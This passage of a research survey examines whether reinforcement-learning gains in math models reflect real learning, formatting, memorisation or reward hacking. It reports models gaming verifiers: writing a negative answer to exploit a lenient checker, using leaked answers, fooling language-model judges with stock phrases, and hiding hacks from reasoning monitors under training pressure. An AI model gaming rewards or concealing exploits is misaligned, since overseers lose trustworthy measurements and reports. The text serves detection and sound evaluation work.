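- **Truncation.** The length limit cuts off the response before the final answer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, found that nearly all outputs from the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

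These losses can be large. Gupta and Joshi, citing the Tülu 3 work, report that the choice of extraction method alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points. They also describe an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these wrong rejections came from differences in language, formatting or notation.

### Prompts and templates for Qwen2.5-Math

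Shao and colleagues measured their gains from a starting accuracy of 49.4%, which depended heavily on the prompt. They tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts, one of which was placeholder Latin text. The last column of the table below divides accuracy by the share of readable responses, assuming the grader marked every unreadable response wrong.

| Prompt | Readable responses | Accuracy | Accuracy among readable responses |
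|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, which asks for a boxed answer | 78.9% | 49.4% | 63% |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 72.1% | 55.8% | 77% |
| A request for a box after the question | 85.4% | 63.2% | 74% |
| Detailed instructions for the last line | 93.1% | 61.6% | 66% |
| Placeholder Latin text | 84.1% | 68.8% | 82% |

The Latin text raised accuracy by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards did. Other irrelevant text did not always help. The last column ranges from 63% to 82%. It would be roughly constant if the prompts affected only presentation, so they also changed how often the model reached the right answer. Shao and colleagues likewise doubt that formatting explains much of the difference.

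Better formatting cannot explain all of the gain from training with ground-truth rewards. With the default prompt, 21.1% of responses were unreadable. Even if all of them contained correct answers, fixing their format would have raised the score only to 70.5%, whereas training raised it to 78.5%.

The format reward raised the model's score to 63.2%, close to the 63% it would have scored if every response had been readable and it had been right equally often. But this gain disappeared when Shao and colleagues also penalised Python, which suggests that much of it came from greater use of code. The penalty could also have lowered accuracy by about as much as better formatting raised it.

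In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found even larger effects from templates. They tested two untrained models using the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template, Qwen's own template, four worked examples, or the bare question.

| Text around the question | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, average of five benchmarks | 1.5B model, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
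| R1 template | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen template | 50.6% | 26.5% | 24.2% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% | 23.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 69.0% | 38.2% | 33.1% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training data contained questions followed directly by their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt most like that data. Llama and DeepSeek models were more likely to answer a question with a suitable template than without one.

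They then trained the 1.5B model with each template and with no template. Given suitable training problems, all three versions reached an average of about 40%. Accuracy rose by about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the Qwen template and 7 with the bare question, and most of the difference between these gains came from the starting scores. Recovery sometimes took more than relearning a layout, though. With the R1 template, the model needed a broad set of training problems to recover fully, while with the Qwen template, the easy word problems of GSM8K were enough to nearly double its accuracy on harder tests.

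*Reasoning or Memorization?* reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The apparent gains from reinforcement learning mostly brought the model back to the score it had reached before that training when run with greedy decoding and no chat template. This suggests that the model was adapting to the template, but does not show whether the earlier score came from memory or skill.

### Gains from a corrected baseline

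Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning with official figures and standardised evaluations. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were too low, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the correctly measured starting model. They suggest the low scores may have come from unsuitable formats, poor answer extraction, sampling temperature, output limits or a lack of worked examples. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they used a starting score of 64.3% from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

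The gains measured in the spurious-reward experiment depend heavily on the choice of baseline. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from three different starting scores to the same final scores.

| Reward | Final accuracy | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% | Gain from 69.0% (no template) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
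| Incorrect | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 | −5.8 |

The comparison is rough because the three baselines come from different test set-ups, but it suggests that most of the gain from random rewards could be obtained without training and that ground-truth rewards kept a clear advantage.

One objection to the essay was that a better evaluation might add the same 15 points to every model, trained or not, and leave the gains unchanged. Its authors agreed that all the models should ideally go through one reliable evaluation, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers had not released their trained models. Prompt experiments by Shao and colleagues partly answer the objection. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with three of the prompts. The starting scores were 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, but the final scores were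 similar. If a better prompt added the same amount before and after training, the final scores would have differed as much as the starting scores did.

### Marking the same responses twice

Comparing prompts cannot fully separate presentation from problem-solving, because a new prompt also changes the model's answers. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by scoring the same responses with different answer-extraction programs.

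Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained models on GSM8K to write their final answer after a marker of four hash signs. A strict program accepted only an answer after the marker. A lenient one used the same answer when there was one, and otherwise took the last number in the response. The gain under the strict program then splits exactly into two parts:

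strict gain = reduction in the gap between the two programs + lenient gain

| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Reduction in the gap | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1% | 75.4% | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2% | 41.5% | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 65.6% | 85.4% | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7% | 91.6% | 14.1 | −0.2 |

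The smallest Qwen model appeared to improve by 64 points, but it had already given most of the newly credited answers without the marker. When Chang and colleagues stopped requiring the marker for reward, the model's average strict gain over three runs fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points. This is strong evidence that learning the marker caused most of the rise.

The last number in a response is not always the model's answer, so the researchers also had two people judge a sample. Based on that sample, the smallest Qwen model gained between 2.1 and 4.8 points in correct answers. These estimates were too uncertain to establish that the model had improved at all, but the strict gain exceeded the human-judged gain by at least 34 points even at the edge of the 95% interval.

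Lyu applied the same approach to models released by other groups, mostly from SimpleRL, a project that trains base models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Lyu tested them on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, extracting answers with programs copied from public code and with a new program that also recognised answers stated in ordinary text. Across four pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, each with one trained and one untrained model, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with the new one. When 46 comparisons were pooled, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses instead.

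The share was close to zero (2.1%) for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, because the untrained one already boxed nearly all its answers when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both trained and untrained models boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, and programs that read only the box showed almost no format gain. Placing answers in boxes therefore cannot explain these models' gains in mathematics. These figures do not measure how much the models gained by finishing responses that had previously contained no readable answer.

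### Legible answers and accepted errors

Format learning reduces the grader's false negatives (correct answers it rejects), while a format exploit adds false positives (wrong answers it accepts). Training rewards both, and either can look like a change of format followed by a higher score.

Lyu gives a clear example of format learning. On a question about a runner's average speed, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model put the letter B in a box. Both answers were correct, but a grader that accepted only boxed answers gave credit only to the trained model. Across 500 questions from the same science test, that grader measured a gain of 30.6 points, while a grader that also accepted answers in ordinary text measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same responses.

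Gupta and Joshi describe an exploit by a policy trained against a language-model judge that tended to accept generic opening phrases. Eventually, 94.26% of the policy's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". This was also a change of format that earned more reward, but the policy had stopped giving answers.

The model from the start of this section could reach the same score in either way:

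| Share of all responses | Start | After format learning | After a format exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 48.75% | 65% | 48.75% |
| Correct but rejected | 16.25% | 0% | 16.25% |
| Wrong but accepted | 0% | 0% | 16.25% |
| Wrong and rejected | 35% | 35% | 18.75% |
| **Measured accuracy** | **48.75%** | **65%** | **65%** |

True accuracy is 65% in all three columns, so even a perfect measurement of it would not distinguish the two changes, which differ in whether the newly accepted answers are correct.

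Whether a change counts as an exploit also depends on the checker. A reward for any non-empty box is given even when the boxed answer is wrong, so always writing a box exploits that reward. A held-out grader that checks the contents still rejects wrong answers, so the same habit only helps the grader find correct ones.

Some gains are hard to classify as either presentation or ability. In a pilot by Lyu with a different prompt, 45% of the untrained model's outputs contained no answer that the new program could read, and most of the gain came from the model giving an answer at all. A model that learns to finish may have become better at solving problems or only learned to stop and guess, which earns some credit on multiple-choice questions like these.

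A learned format can also lower a score. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put its answer after the four hash signs in 95% of responses when Chang and colleagues asked it to. After training that rewarded boxed answers, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, mostly because the model used a box instead. One of these models was then tested on MATH-500 with instructions to use the hash signs. Its score fell by 10.4 points under the strict program but hardly changed when Math-Verify searched the whole response. Under the usual diagnostic, this fall would count as a sign of hacking, although the model had mainly kept boxing its answers, which the strict program did not recognise.

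## What evidence separates learning from gaming

A single training run can both improve a model's mathematics and teach it to exploit the verifier. Researchers therefore need to test for each separately, because evidence about one may have no bearing on the other.

How far a result should change someone's belief depends on how likely it was under each possibility. For an exploit, Bayes' rule gives:

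new odds = old odds × P(result | exploit) / P(result | no exploit)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. In this invented example, a researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that training has produced an exploit, which is odds of 1 to 9.

| Result | Chance with an exploit | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio | New belief in an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy rises | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
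| The reward pulls away from an independent grader's marks | 70% | 5% | 14 | 61% |
| The reward does not pull away | 30% | 95% | 0.32 | 3% |

Rising held-out accuracy does not change the probability of an exploit, because it is equally likely with or without one. A widening gap between that accuracy and the independent grader's scores multiplies the odds of an exploit by 14. If a second grader found the same gap, the odds would multiply by 14 again, raising the probability to 96%, but only if the two graders' mistakes were unrelated. A second grader with the same faults as the first would add much less evidence.

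### Did ability grow?

A control run repeats the training with a reward that ignores correctness, such as a coin toss or a format check. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, ground-truth rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.7 points more than random rewards did, and by 15.3 points more than the format reward did. The estimate of how much correct verdicts contributed therefore depends on the control, and also on chance, because runs with random rewards can end with very different accuracies.

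Controls help to identify the cause of a gain, but they don't show whether the gain is real. OLMo2 sometimes became much better at new word problems even when coin tosses decided its rewards. Beating a control also doesn't rule out an exploit. The run in which the policy hacked a fine-tuned judge had gained more than 17 points at its best checkpoint, and random rewards barely helped the same model in other experiments.

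Repeating the experiment on a second model family shows whether a gain depends on something peculiar to the first. If the second model doesn't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because that model may be too weak to learn from any reward. Exploits may also depend on the model family. Gupta and Joshi describe a *Countdown-Code* experiment in which six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained a hack. Two of them, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the others, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

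Comparing the trained model with the starting model under its best prompt excludes gains that prompting alone could produce. The comparison is unfair to the trained model if researchers try many prompts for the starting model on the test problems and keep the highest score, since some of that score will be luck. They can avoid this by choosing prompts on other problems and running the same prompt search for both models. If the test problems were not in the training data, the trained model cannot have recalled them, but it may still gain from better formatting or a lenient grader.

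Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, helps to show whether training has brought new problems within reach. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, which the starting model solves 30% and 10% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen from 20% to 50%, but pass@16 has fallen from 91% to 50%. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang saw a similar fall when they trained a model on its own wrong answers. Its pass@k ended below the starting model's for every k above 1.

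A fall in pass@k does not by itself indicate an exploit, because correct rewards can also make a model's answers less varied, which lowers the chance that a rare correct answer turns up. A high pass@k can also mislead, because each extra attempt adds another chance of a grading error or a lucky guess. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, a model that never solves a problem will still have a pass@100 of about 63%.

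### Changes on individual problems

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some problems falls. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training that uses no reference answers. The model trains on the test problems themselves, writing 64 solutions to each, and is rewarded for solutions that match its most common answer.

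The researchers trained three models and compared their accuracy on each problem over the first three checkpoints with their accuracy over the last five. Across AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. The MATH-500 results varied greatly between models.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Problems lost | Problems newly learned |
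|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The definitions exaggerate the imbalance. A problem counts as lost if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points. It counts as newly learned only if its accuracy starts below 15% and reaches at least 50%. A problem that rises from 20% to 90% is in neither group, and one the model learns very early may count as solved from the start. This helps explain how Qwen3-4B could gain 36 points while learning almost nothing by this measure.

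The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues report that the model's accuracy fell by an average of 63 points on the problems it lost. If that average applies to the 53.8% of MATH-500 problems it lost, accuracy on the rest must have risen by about 91 points on average for pass@1 to rise by 8 points. The pass@1 score may come from an earlier checkpoint than the loss figures. The study gives good reason to examine individual problems, but its ratio of losses to gains is much less reliable.

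The damage also had a cause absent from ordinary RLVR. Once a model made the same mistake in most of its answers to a problem, the reward reinforced that mistake and penalized correct answers. A sound reference answer would have prevented this.

Per-problem comparisons need many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem half the time both before and after training, its measured accuracy over four attempts at each stage has a 29% chance of differing by 50 percentage points or more. Grouping similar problems reduces this noise and can show where a gain came from. In an audio task that Gupta and Joshi cite, about two thirds of one improvement came from a single template.

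### Did an exploit grow?

The most direct test is to regrade the policy's own training answers with a reference grader at successive checkpoints. This test examines the answers that earned reward, so it can catch an exploit that held-out problems might never trigger.

The reference grader will make mistakes too. Let q be the hacked share of accepted answers, d the fraction of accepted errors that the reference grader catches, and f the fraction of accepted correct answers that it wrongly rejects. Then:

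share of accepted answers that the reference grader rejects = q × d + (1 − q) × f

In the invented training run, the hacked share rose from 5% to 20% and then to 41%. Two reference graders would give very different pictures of it:

| Reference grader | Start | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of accepted errors, rejects 5% of correct answers | 9% | 20% | 36% |
| Catches 5% of accepted errors, rejects 5% of correct answers | 5% | 5% | 5% |

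The first grader is imperfect but shows the exploit growing. The second shares most of the verifier's faults, so its figures stay flat. A rise in f can also be a false alarm. If the policy adopts unusual notation that the reference grader cannot read, f will grow even though no more answers are wrong.

Rescoring is most reliable where a program can calculate the true reward for every rollout, as in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. There, a four-billion-parameter model had to name the features of a request that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. One faulty verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 steps, the faulty verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation named eight features when only three mattered. Training with the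 exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871, so the faulty verifier both lowered the true score and prevented this gain.

In most mathematics training, the reference grader is another language model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is also vulnerable to the kind of exploit they found. Gupta and Joshi report that, in another study, single symbols and stock opening phrases got GPT-4o to accept wrong answers 14.6% of the time on average, compared with 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. A weakness of that size would make an exploit look smaller but would not hide it completely.

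Using several graders helps less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. The survey cites a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. To reduce this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues chose the three reference models on their panel from different developers. These models agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other, but the researchers still treat the panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth.

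A policy can also learn to fool a grader that played no part in its training. In work that Gupta and Joshi summarise, policies trained against judges that reason step by step learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge used as the gold standard. One policy reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark this way. In such a case, the gap between the two judges' scores would stay small while the exploit grew. Short mathematical answers give a policy less opportunity to persuade a judge, but this result is still a reason to have people or exact programs check at least some of them.

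### Repairs, human labels and impossible problems

After developers repair a fault in the verifier, they can rescore saved training outputs with the new version. The drop in reward at each checkpoint shows how much of the reward depended on the fault and when that dependence began. In the invented run, a perfect repair would remove 2 points of reward at the start, 15 in the middle and 35 late in training. Finding out how accurate the policy could have become with a sound verifier requires a new training run, because the faulty verifier had already shaped the policy's saved answers.

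This method finds only the faults that the developers repaired. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that became much harder to fool after fine-tuning on the texts that had fooled it. False positives during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, but a new search found other texts that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Repairing a verifier can also introduce new errors. When language models wrote additional tests for coding tasks, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. In mathematics, Xin found that changing Math-Verify's settings alone can alter many verdicts. Some of the drop in reward after a repair may therefore come from the new version rejecting correct answers.

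Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone cannot in general reveal accepted errors, but people can estimate the hacked share directly by marking a random sample of accepted answers. The precision of this estimate depends on the sample size. If a sample of 100 contains no errors, the hacked share could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. Comparing samples of 100 from two checkpoints would probably reveal a rise from 5% to 20%, but not one from 5% to 8%.

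Human labels are also least reliable on the hardest problems, where markers make mistakes or rely on the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, markers who rely on it will repeat the verifier's error. A random sample may miss an exploit that works on only a few kinds of problem.

Problems with no valid answer don't need a reference grader. Suppose a problem asks for an even prime number greater than 2. No such number exists, so the verifier is wrong whenever it accepts a number. If the acceptance rate on such problems climbs from 1% to 30% during training, the policy has almost certainly learned something that gets wrong answers accepted.

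A rate near zero is much weaker evidence. An exploit based on close estimates would not appear here, because an impossible problem has no correct value to estimate. The policy might also recognise that the problem is impossible and behave differently than it does on ordinary ones. Developers must decide in advance how to score a reply that correctly says no such prime exists.

### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

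Other methods look for exploits in how the model reaches its answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an exploit usually takes less effort than solving the problem. Its test, TRACE, cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately. The score is the area under the curve of average reward plotted against the share of the reasoning completed.

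TRACE scores an answer by the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning written. If a model earns no reward until it has written 80% of its reasoning and full reward after that, the area is 0.2. If another model can earn full reward after only 10%, the area is 0.9, which suggests that most of its written reasoning was unnecessary. TRACE flags an answer when its score exceeds the model's average score before training.

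The researchers planted two kinds of loophole in mathematics training. In one, the prompt disguised the correct answer as a problem number. In the other, the verifier accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. One model, asked to count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions, calculated 115,200 and answered −115,200. The correct count is 48. The model's reasoning looked like an ordinary attempt, so a second language model reading it had little chance of spotting the exploit.

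The experiments measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags. A perfect detector scores 1. TRACE scored close to 1 on a model that had learned to use the disguised answers in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a smaller monitor scored less than 0.1. TRACE still scored above 0.8 when only a quarter of the mathematics data contained disguised answers, or when half of it used the faulty verifier.

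TRACE has several weaknesses:

- If the starting model already uses an exploit, the threshold will be too high.
- A model that keeps writing after it has found the answer will get a high score without cheating.
- A memorised answer would probably also be available early, so a high score may not distinguish recall from an exploit.
- On multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess, the written reasoning may have little to do with the answer.

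### Gradient fingerprints

TRACE needs only the model's outputs and a way to interrupt the model. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's parameters. For each response, its method, GRIFT, calculates which small parameter changes in five layers would make the response more likely, then compresses the result into a short list of numbers called the fingerprint.

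A clustering program then divides the fingerprints into two groups. Someone inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group to decide which group contains the hacks. In the experiments, strong language models did this. Each remaining response gets a score based on its distance from the two centres.

On multiple-choice logic questions, GRIFT reached an F1 of about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.4 for a monitor that read the reasoning. In code, the figures were about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. In mathematics with disguised answers, GRIFT detected hacks from the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE reached at most 0.53 and the monitor 0.43. TRACE's near-perfect result came later in training, after the hacking model had begun to earn more reward than an honest one. GRIFT, by contrast, became less accurate once hacks made up more than 90% of the responses, because its clustering program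 tends to form groups of similar size.

The fingerprints were accurate enough to help repair a mathematics model that had partly learned to use the disguised answers. The researchers sampled more responses from the model, kept those that seemed honest and fine-tuned the model on them.

| Training | True accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Loophole left in place throughout | 5.7% |
| Partly hacked starting point | 30.5% |
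| Fine-tuned on a random selection of accepted answers | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuned on answers selected by TRACE | 35.0% |
| Fine-tuned on answers selected by GRIFT | 37.1% |
| No loophole during training | 48.4% |

The experiments behind these results used leaked answers and lucky guesses. Of the two methods, only TRACE was tested on a faulty verifier in mathematics, and that verifier's fault, accepting every negative number, was unusually simple. Neither set of experiments shows how well the method would detect close estimates or a fault that nobody planted.

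Mahmoud and colleagues developed another internal measure for training on lists of criteria. It compares the probability the policy assigns to a response with and without the criteria in its prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. Across four runs, the measure correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. It can indicate when real improvement has stopped, but not which answers are wrong. It also needs written criteria, which ordinary mathematics training does not have.

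### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

Sometimes a model describes a shortcut in its reasoning, which is strong evidence that it took one. Silence about shortcuts is weaker evidence that it took none, especially if training has discouraged the model from mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common during the run, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

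If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, while the number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Anyone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that hacking was declining.

If honest responses never mention a hack, the same figures imply that a response's silence about hacking becomes weaker evidence against a hack over the run. That silence would divide the odds of a hack by about 9 at the start, but by less than 3 by the end.

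In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate. Reading the reasoning can thus remain useful if training puts no pressure on it, though the model may not need to spell out a simple exploit, such as the minus sign in the book problem. Wang and colleagues expect TRACE to lose its value too if developers penalise high scores during training, because the model could learn exploits that work only after it has reasoned in full.

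### Four explanations and what each predicts

The table below compares four explanations for rising reward and accuracy. The results listed are typical when the reference grader is sound, but a particular run may differ.

| Evidence | Learning alone | Learning with an exploit | Format or elicitation | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and accuracy on an older benchmark | Both rise | Both rise | Both rise | Both rise |
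| Control run with random or format rewards | Gains much less | Gains much less | May gain nearly as much | May gain nearly as much |
| Starting model with its best prompt | Stays well behind | Stays well behind | Comes close | May come close |
| Accuracy on new problems of the same kind | Rises | Rises if learning outweighs the exploit | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Pass@k for large k | Often rises | Varies | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
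| Reference grader on accepted training answers | Rejects few throughout | Rejects a growing share | Rejects few throughout | Rejects few throughout |
| Saved outputs after a verifier repair | Reward hardly changes | Reward falls most at later checkpoints | Reward hardly changes | Reward hardly changes |
| Problems with no valid answer | Acceptance stays near zero | Acceptance may rise | Acceptance stays near zero | Acceptance stays near zero |
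| TRACE score | Stays near its starting level | Rises if the exploit is easier than solving | Stays near its starting level | May rise |

The explanations can also combine. A policy may recall some test answers, format the rest better and exploit the verifier on a few kinds of problem. Separating learning alone from learning with an exploit takes evidence about the accepted answers. The first five kinds of evidence do little to separate the two, even when they rule out formatting and memorisation.

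### A protocol for reporting results

Other researchers can make these comparisons only if a study publishes enough information. Gupta and Joshi propose the following protocol, based on problems they found across the 58 studies they surveyed.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its identity, version and settings for extracting answers; how finely it judges and any output limit; the grader used for evaluation, separately |
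| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or the index J and its margin of error, measured when training starts and again when it ends, using the policy's own answers; whether the errors are random or systematic; attempts to fool a model-based verifier; the share of invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted reward alongside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; pass@k as well as pass@1; variation between runs; no use of entropy as a sign of healthy training |
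| Evaluation | More than one model family; random-reward and format-reward controls; benchmarks newer than the model and a test for contamination; results by problem and category |
| Training without reference answers | How often the rewards are right, and not only how often the model's chosen labels are |
| Data and release | Checks of the reference answers; removal of hacks from example solutions used in training; the verifier's verdicts and the code |

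The accuracy of rewards can differ greatly from the accuracy of the labels used to assign them. In one experiment that used majority votes as labels, only 37% of the labels were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers differ from it, so they correctly receive no reward.

The most useful evidence for detecting an exploit is the verifier's error rate on the policy's own outputs, measured at the start and end of training. In the invented run, the false-positive rate rises from about 3% to 70%, which a single check at the start would miss. Reporting only J would be less informative because it combines false positives and false negatives, so a fall in one can hide a rise in the other.

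The protocol does not require a comparison with the starting model under its best prompt, although that comparison removes much of the apparent gain in some published results. It also does not require human labels on accepted answers. Without those labels, a study could follow every item in the protocol and still miss an exploit that its trusted grader also accepts.
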